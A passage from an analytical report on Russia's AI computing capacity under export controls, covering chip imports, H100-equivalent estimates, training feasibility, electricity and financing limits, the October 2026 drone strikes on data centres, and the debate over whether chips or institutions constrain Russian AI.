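Critics of the controls point to the foreign parts that still reach Russia. Gerut cites an analysis in which Ukraine's anti-corruption agency counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them of American origin. Most such parts are cheap chips that manufacturers sell by the billion for cars and household goods. Congress acknowledged in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that export controls imposed by a single country are generally less effective for widely available items.

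Defenders of the controls reply that a control can work without stopping every shipment. The Finnish authorities tell businesses that "No sanctions are fully effective", but argue that sanctions weaken Russia's ability to continue the war. On this view, controls should be judged against what Russia would have bought without them.

Russia's imports of AI servers can be large compared with pre-war trade and still be far below what Russian companies would have bought without sanctions. Nvidia's figures allow a rough estimate of the gap in 2024. In 2022, the company expected to lose $100 million a quarter in Russia, about 2.7% of its data-centre revenue at the time. The same share of its data-centre revenue in May–July 2024, $26.3 billion, would have been about $700 million. Shreya's servers were worth about $180 million every three months, roughly a quarter of that amount. The real reduction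 could have been much smaller, because Russia might not have kept its share of the market as it grew, and other suppliers were also shipping accelerators.

Higher prices in 2026 cut purchases further. The $300 million that bought Shreya's 1,111 servers would buy 300 at the Russian price of $1 million each, or about 630 at the American price. Newer servers are faster, so Russia would not lose computing power in the same proportion, but a Russian buyer gets roughly half as much for its money as an American one.

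This is a considerable handicap for a company that wants to train large models, but it matters much less to a drone maker. Even at the $3,000 or so that dealers reportedly quoted to Sarov, an embedded module is a small part of the cost of a cruise missile. The critics have the better case on modules, because modest quantities are enough and Ukrainian investigators keep finding new ones. But the evidence on data-centre accelerators since 2024 favours the defenders.

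Better data could settle more of the argument. Each explanation for the fall in imports implies a different pattern in quantities and prices:

| Explanation | Imports of GPU servers | Gap between Russian and American prices |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter enforcement | Fall in Russia | Widens |
| Payment trouble | Fall, especially for small buyers | Widens through bank and agent fees |
| World shortage | Deliveries slow in many countries | Changes little |
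| Russian import order | Fall for the removed brands | Widens mainly for those brands |
| High Russian interest rates | Fall | Narrows as demand weakens |
| Hidden trade | Fall only in the records | Widens only if concealment is expensive |

To tell them apart, researchers would need prices for the same server model in Moscow, Dubai and the United States over several years, with taxes and fees listed separately. They would also need customs records for 2025 and 2026 that name the model, as the Indian records did. Comparing these records with sales in the transit countries could reveal servers that left a dealer's warehouse but never appeared in a Russian declaration. Matching the serial numbers of machines found in Russia with the manufacturers' sales dates would show how long each one took to get there.

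## How much AI compute Russia has and what it can do with it

No public source gives a total for the AI accelerators installed in Russia. Companies keep information about their data centres confidential, and most chips imported since 2022 can't be traced after a trading company resold them. The machines and shipments on record have about as much computing power as 10,000 H100s. The real total in late 2026 is probably equivalent to between 8,000 and 30,000 H100s, with 15,000 as a best guess.

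### Adding up the known hardware

To add up different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts them to H100-equivalents. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed with 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second. An A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100. The older V100 counts as 0.13, which the table bases on its 16-bit speed because its fastest circuits don't handle 8-bit numbers.

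| Hardware | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six pre-war AI machines | about 5,900 | about 1,600 | Leaves out clusters whose owners did not enter the TOP500 ranking, and any later damage |
| Dell servers from India, April–August 2024 | 7,984 | about 8,000 | Covers one supplier over five months; nobody knows how many still work |
| Moscow State University's newer machine | Not published | 100–400 | The university's speed figure does not give the number format |
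| Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, Dubna | 16 | 16 | The chips may have come from the Indian shipments |

The university's machine has a stated speed of 400 "AI petaflops", which could mean about 100 H100s at Nvidia's highest 8-bit rating or about 400 at the ordinary 16-bit one. It is probably the computer that T-invariant describes as a classified complex, which the university assembled under sanctions with components from a Chinese firm that trades on AliExpress. The university announced it as the second or third most powerful supercomputer in the world. If the 400 petaflops figure is right, that claim is not credible, because even 400 H100s would make the machine only somewhat faster than Sber's pre-war Christofari Neo.

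Independent datasets are of limited help in estimating Russia's compute. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power by user cover five American developers and no Russian ones. Its estimates of who owns the world's AI chips (Epoch AI, 2026) assign every Huawei Ascend to Chinese customers because it found no evidence of significant sales abroad. Any Ascends in Russia would therefore be counted in the Chinese total.

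MWS Cloud's *Перспективы ИТ-рынка* (2026), a market study by the cloud arm of MTS, puts Russian sales of AI equipment at 90 billion roubles in 2024 and about 112 billion (roughly $1.3 billion) in 2025. As a rough check, the $300 million of servers from India would be nearly a third of the 2024 figure, which is plausible for one unusually large supplier. The consultancy TAdviser gives a much lower total for 2025, 62.7 billion roubles, perhaps because it counted accelerators while MWS Cloud counted whole machines. MWS Cloud adds up the revenue of more than 1,200 companies, so its total would miss sales by a front company outside that group.

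The upper end of the range makes generous allowances for what the records miss:

- The 113 Indian servers without published specifications could hold about 900 accelerators.
- If the software company Kodik is right that thousands of GPU servers arrived in 2024, roughly 900 or more came from other suppliers. At eight accelerators each, they would add about 7,000.
- If half of TAdviser's 2025 total paid for data-centre accelerators at $50,000 each, that would add another 7,500.
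- A few thousand more for 2022, 2023 and 2026 would bring the total close to 30,000.

These allowances are probably too high. Many GPU servers hold two or four modest cards, and the most popular accelerator in Russia in 2025 was a cheap gaming card. The best guess therefore includes only about a quarter of the allowances. The lower end assumes that Yandex has lost all three of its supercomputers and that a tenth of the Indian H100s have failed.

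None of these figures includes gaming cards or embedded modules, which add little capacity for training large models.

The best guess is that Russia has about 0.1% of the computing power Nvidia has sold. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

### A GPT-4-sized training run

The 7,984 H100s from India are the largest group of accelerators in the estimate, so they are a useful basis for estimating what Russia could train. Each can perform 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, for a combined peak of 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A well-run training job typically achieves about 40% of peak, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

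OpenAI has never published how much compute it used to train GPT-4, released in 2023, but outside estimates put it at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, that training would take about 73 days. Training with 8-bit numbers could in theory halve the time, because the H100 handles them twice as fast, but it is harder to do without losing accuracy.

This calculation assumes that all 7,984 accelerators are in one cluster with a fast network, but there is no evidence that they are. If eight buyers had split them equally, each would have about 1,000 H100s and need about 19 months for the same run.

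The calculation also leaves out breakdowns. While training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same failure rate per chip, a training run on a Russian cluster half that size would stop about four times a day. The Russian owner would have no warranty for the failed chips.

The public machines are far weaker. Chervonenkis, Yandex's largest, would take more than three years on its own. CNews, citing a source who spoke to Forbes, describes Yandex's three machines as independent nodes that can be in different places, so combining them would be difficult.

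### The distance to American and Chinese laboratories

A cluster that could reproduce GPT-4 would still have far less compute than the leading laboratories of 2026. The table compares Russia with two American and two Chinese developers, though information on the Chinese ones is incomplete.

| | H100-equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All of Russia | 8,000–30,000 | Late 2026 |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | End of 2025 |
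| Anthropic | Over 1 million | End of 2025 |
| Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic | 470,000 | End of 2025 |
| ByteDance's order of Huawei chips | about 140,000 | 2026 |
| DeepSeek's reported allocation of Huawei chips | about 8,000 | 2026 |

The American figures come from Epoch AI, which estimated OpenAI's from the electrical capacity the company disclosed, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Both American figures are a year old, and OpenAI's computing power grew more than fourfold during 2025, so the gap is almost certainly wider now.

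OpenAI's entire end-2025 capacity could finish the GPT-4-sized run in about eight hours, but OpenAI has to divide that capacity among research, training and hundreds of millions of users. The Indiana campus is a fairer comparison because it is a single site. In the same 73 days and at the same efficiency, it could do about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training, which would take the Indian H100s almost twelve years. This figure is an estimate of the site's capacity rather than the size of an actual training run, which laboratories now rarely publish.

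The Chinese figures are rougher and cover only part of what each company has. ByteDance's comes from dividing its $5.6 billion order for Ascend 950PR chips by $20,000, the price per chip that Epoch AI assumes for the better-equipped 950DT. The 950PR probably costs less, so the number of chips is probably higher.

DeepSeek trained its earlier V3 model, which impressed developers worldwide, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China. Russia imported nearly four times as many H100s in five months of 2024. The V3 figure covers only the final training run and not the experiments before it, but it shows that a strong laboratory can do a great deal with a few thousand accelerators.

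### What Sber and Yandex have built

Sber's best-known models are the GigaChat family. AsiaOne reports that the bank also presented an updated version of its video generator, Kandinsky, and a new generation of humanoid robots at its November 2026 conference.

GigaChat 3 Ultra, which Sber released as an open-weight model in November 2025, has about 700 billion parameters but uses only about 36 billion for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the compute needed for training, so the 6*ND* formula counts only the parameters in use. Training on an illustrative 10 trillion tokens would take 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about eight months on Christofari Neo and eight days on the Indian H100s. Sber says it trained the model from scratch, which is weak evidence that the bank has more hardware than it had in 2021, because an eight-month run on Christofari Neo would be slow but possible.

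Yandex has trained smaller models from scratch and adapted foreign ones. The company says it trained YandexGPT 5 Lite, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. That takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or six weeks on its Chervonenkis supercomputer. For the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro, Yandex started from Alibaba's Qwen. This makes sense because Yandex has a few thousand A100s, which can train a small model in weeks but would need many months to train a large one.

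Few independent test results exist for these models, and most are old. CSET's *While the US and China compete for AI dominance* (2025), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre, summarises a March 2025 Business Insider article in which GigaChat MAX performed worse than its American and Chinese counterparts. Sber has since replaced that model. The best-known Russian-language benchmark, MERA, comes from an industry alliance that Sber helped found, so a good score there is not fully independent evidence.

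The journalist Mironenko similarly writes in *How Russia is losing the AI race* that Russia has a search engine to rival Google and very good voice assistants, but no generative model that can compete with the latest versions of ChatGPT. Mironenko adds that Russian companies began serious work on language models only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By then the chip ban was nine months old, so while American and Chinese competitors could order thousands of accelerators, Sber and Yandex had to use what they already owned or could find.

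bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025) reports a more optimistic estimate from industry leaders, who put Russia about six months behind its global competitors in September 2025. This could be true of the best products available in Russia but not of models trained from scratch there, because a company that adapts a Chinese open-weight model starts only as far behind as that model is, whatever hardware the company owns.

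### Enough for most customers

Most Russian buyers want to run AI models, not train large ones. CNews interviewed large customers and manufacturers between July and September 2026 and found that most customers needed balanced systems for inference and AI agents rather than the largest clusters. They also wanted one supplier to take responsibility for the whole system.

Russia's stock looks much more adequate for this. The bank assistant in the earlier example would need about 12 servers with eight H100s each, so the 998 servers from India could run about 80 such assistants. Uneven demand and larger models would reduce that number, perhaps by a lot, but the country's biggest companies could probably still run the assistants they want.

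But demand is growing quickly. ServerNews reports that the cloud provider Reg.Oblako found a 507% rise in the use of rented GPUs in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, though this comes from one provider's study and may start from a low base. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) reports that the most widely used GPU among surveyed Russian companies was Nvidia's A4000. This 2021 workstation card has 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for a 10-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, so many of these companies run small models or compressed versions of larger ones.

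Deploying a leading language model in Russia cost an average of 38.8 million roubles (roughly $500,000) in summer 2026, up from 13.7 million a year before, according to MWS Cloud calculations reported by CNews. More expensive hardware explains part of the increase, but the leading models have probably also become bigger. MWS Cloud rents out computing power, so it benefits if buying hardware looks expensive.

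### Electricity and money

Accelerators need power, and Moscow is running short of it. TechCentral.ie's *Russia shuts down 38 data centres due to energy crisis* (2026) reports that the Moscow region has 75% of Russia's commercial data-centre capacity and that new grid connections there have become almost impossible to get. Approval often takes more than a year. Official plans point to a power deficit in Moscow of 1.6 gigawatts in 2030 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2042.

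Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that Moscow had about 50 megawatts of free capacity left, and that finding a site for a 60-megawatt data centre could take up to three years. German Gref has said that Sber needs at least 200 megawatts and ideally 300 to 400. T-Bank was struggling to find sites for two 50-megawatt data centres.

But the accelerators Russia already has use little of this. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.45 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. At that rate, 15,000 H100s, the best guess for the whole country, need 22 megawatts, plus cooling. That is less than 1% of the 2.6 gigawatts that Russian data centres used in 2024, and less than the free capacity left in Moscow alone. A 300-megawatt site could supply about 200,000 H100s, over thirteen times as many. Electricity would become the tighter limit only if Russia could get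 far more chips than it does now.

Operators could also build training clusters elsewhere, such as in parts of Siberia with cheap hydroelectric power, since these clusters don't have to be near their users. They would still need a grid connection, a good network link, engineers and a loan.

Getting a loan may be the hardest part of building a data centre in Russia. TechCentral.ie reports that developers suspended 38 data-centre projects worth 168.6 billion roubles (about $2 billion) over three years. That sum is probably the projects' planned cost, and developers may have spent little of it, although the article calls it an investment loss. Active construction fell by more than 41% between May 2023 and May 2026. Only 42 projects, worth 282 billion roubles, were being built, while a further 128, with expected investment of 1 trillion roubles, were being planned.

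High interest rates explain much of the problem. A data centre typically takes ten years to earn back its initial cost, or about 10% a year. The central bank's key rate was 14.25% in June 2026, down from a peak of 21%. A developer that borrowed the full cost even at the key rate would owe more in interest each year than the data centre earned. Large banks and state companies can pay from their own profits, but the commercial providers that rent computing power to others depend heavily on loans. These figures cover data centres of every kind, most of which would never have held many accelerators.

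### The October 2026 strikes

Ukrainian drones then hit some of Russia's existing data centres, including three belonging to Yandex between 7 and 11 October 2026 and one belonging to Sber in Balakovo, on the Volga, on 14 October. A site in the Leningrad region that serves the social network VK was damaged on 18 October, according to *Centra danych w Rosji* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw think tank OSW. The attacks affected half of Yandex's six data centres in Russia (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*).

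The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) puts the sites hit in October at roughly 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. It links this figure to an article on the Yandex strikes from 12 October, two days before the attack on Balakovo, so the 11% may cover only Yandex's sites, in which case the share including Sber's would be higher. Most services were working again by November, but full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex said about 3% of the affected cloud customers' data was permanently lost.

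The two sites that housed Yandex's three supercomputers shut down completely. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were in Sasovo, and Galushkin was in Vladimir. The four specialists T-invariant interviewed were convinced that the company's computing capacity had been seriously damaged, according to an article Meduza republished as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026).

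The specialists pointed to Yandex's cooling systems, which draw in outside air, filter it and blow it through the server racks. In a fire, the fans can pull soot onto circuit boards even if the flames never reach them. The carbon in soot conducts electricity, so it can cause short circuits. Other products of the fire corrode metal. Cleaning could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years. That summer Yandex had begun to introduce liquid cooling, which offers better protection, but the specialists doubted that it had finished.

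Yandex denied the damage. The company said all three machines had survived and technicians were already setting them up at new sites, CNews reported on 26 October. Yandex gave no date for restarting them.

Yandex's machines most likely survived with some losses and stood idle for several weeks or more. The company knows their condition, whereas the specialists were inferring it from the building's design, but it also had good reason to reassure customers and investors. Moving the machines suggests that most of the hardware works, because Yandex would have had little reason to rush to install burnt servers elsewhere. Some boards may still be faulty, and soot can cause failures months later.

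Together the three hold about 12% of the known stock in H100-equivalents. Losing them would hurt Yandex but remove only a small part of Russia's computing power, because the Indian H100s provide more than all the pre-war machines combined. The Indian H100s also weaken Meduza's warning that Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan as early as November. That may be true of publicly announced supercomputers, but it is much less likely to be true of all accelerators, since Kazakhstan's national machine has only 500 to 1,000 of them and its larger cluster is due to open in 2027.

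The strikes may matter more because they raise costs. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites market participants who thought it nearly impossible to obtain many servers before the end of the year. Other operators had begun paying for protection against drones and expected to pass the expense on to customers. A company that fears another attack also has reason to spread its accelerators over several sites, which suits inference but makes a large training run harder.

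### Putin's list of obstacles

Vladimir Putin told Sber's conference on 26 November 2026 that the bottlenecks in the technological race were shortages of electricity and power grids and the complexity of the "component base", the usual Russian term for electronic parts. Overcoming them would take huge new investment, AsiaOne reports.

Putin's remarks in Russian, as reported in Vesti's *Путин обозначил барьеры для развития ИИ* (2026), are about the AI race in general. He mentioned the giant computing centres being built around the world but did not say that Russia in particular was short of power. According to Moskva 24, he also warned that AI's long-term commercial success was not guaranteed.

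A week earlier Putin had sounded more confident, saying in Moskva 24's *У России есть электроэнергия для развития ИИ* (2026) that Russia has the electricity for AI and pointing to its reserves of oil, gas and coal. The two statements are compatible, because a country can have plenty of fuel and still lack the power stations, lines and substations to supply a particular building. Still, it is striking that Putin put electricity first and chips last. Many countries are short of electricity, and a Russian leader can discuss that shortage without conceding that sanctions work.

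### Chips or institutions

Aleksei Kiselev, an economist writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) that Russia's main problem is its lack of secure property rights, independent courts and political competition, which technology needs. In his account, the war, sanctions and the emigration of specialists widened a gap that already existed. He cites the late historian of science Loren Graham, who told a Russian audience in 2016 that the country was good at inventing technology but always failed to commercialise it.

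Kiselev's best example is Nebius, the company that Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, set up in the Netherlands. In 2025 it signed a multi-billion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev argues that a company based in Russia could not have won such a contract, partly because no global corporation would risk giving Russian state agencies access to its data. The example shows that Russian engineers and managers can succeed elsewhere. It doesn't show whether institutions or chips made the difference, because moving to the Netherlands gave Volozh both Dutch institutions and legal access to Nvidia's accelerators.

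China also lacks political competition and independent courts, yet it has produced DeepSeek, Qwen and a serious competitor to Nvidia, so authoritarian rule alone can't explain Russia's position. This comparison weakens Kiselev's point about political power more than his points about investment and emigration, because China has a far larger economy, much more private capital and engineers who mostly stay.

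The pre-war record suggests that a lack of talent has held Russia back more than a lack of chips. When Russian companies could still buy accelerators freely, their six AI machines together only matched one American supercomputer, and Sber's technology chief said talent was the main difficulty. Since then, Russia has imported thousands of H100s from India, but no Russian model has matched what DeepSeek achieved with 2,048 H800s. That may be because the chips were spread across many buyers, or because Russia had lost too many of the people who could use them.

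Prices suggest that money and skills are not the only limits. A Russian buyer pays about twice the American price for an AI server, and some still buy. Few companies would accept such a premium if money or skills were all that held them back. Kirill Chernovol of the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow research centre, also emphasises computing power. He argues that the investment it requires will keep most countries from competing with the United States and China, though he thinks Russia could join the second rank.

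By MWS Cloud's figures, Russians spent about $4.2 billion on AI equipment from 2022 to 2025. That money could have bought roughly 120,000 H100s at $34,000 each, including a share of the server, which is eight times the best guess for what Russia has. This gap exaggerates the effect of the chip ban, because companies would have spent some of the money on other equipment even without sanctions. But they might also have spent more in total if chips had been easy to get.

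Even 120,000 H100s would be a fourteenth of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year, which is twelve times what all Russian buyers spent on AI equipment and equal to about a third of Russia's IT market. With access to chips, Russia could probably have competed with mid-sized Chinese laboratories if it had also kept its engineers. It would still have trailed the leaders because Russian companies lacked the money, and Kiselev explains that part of the gap better.
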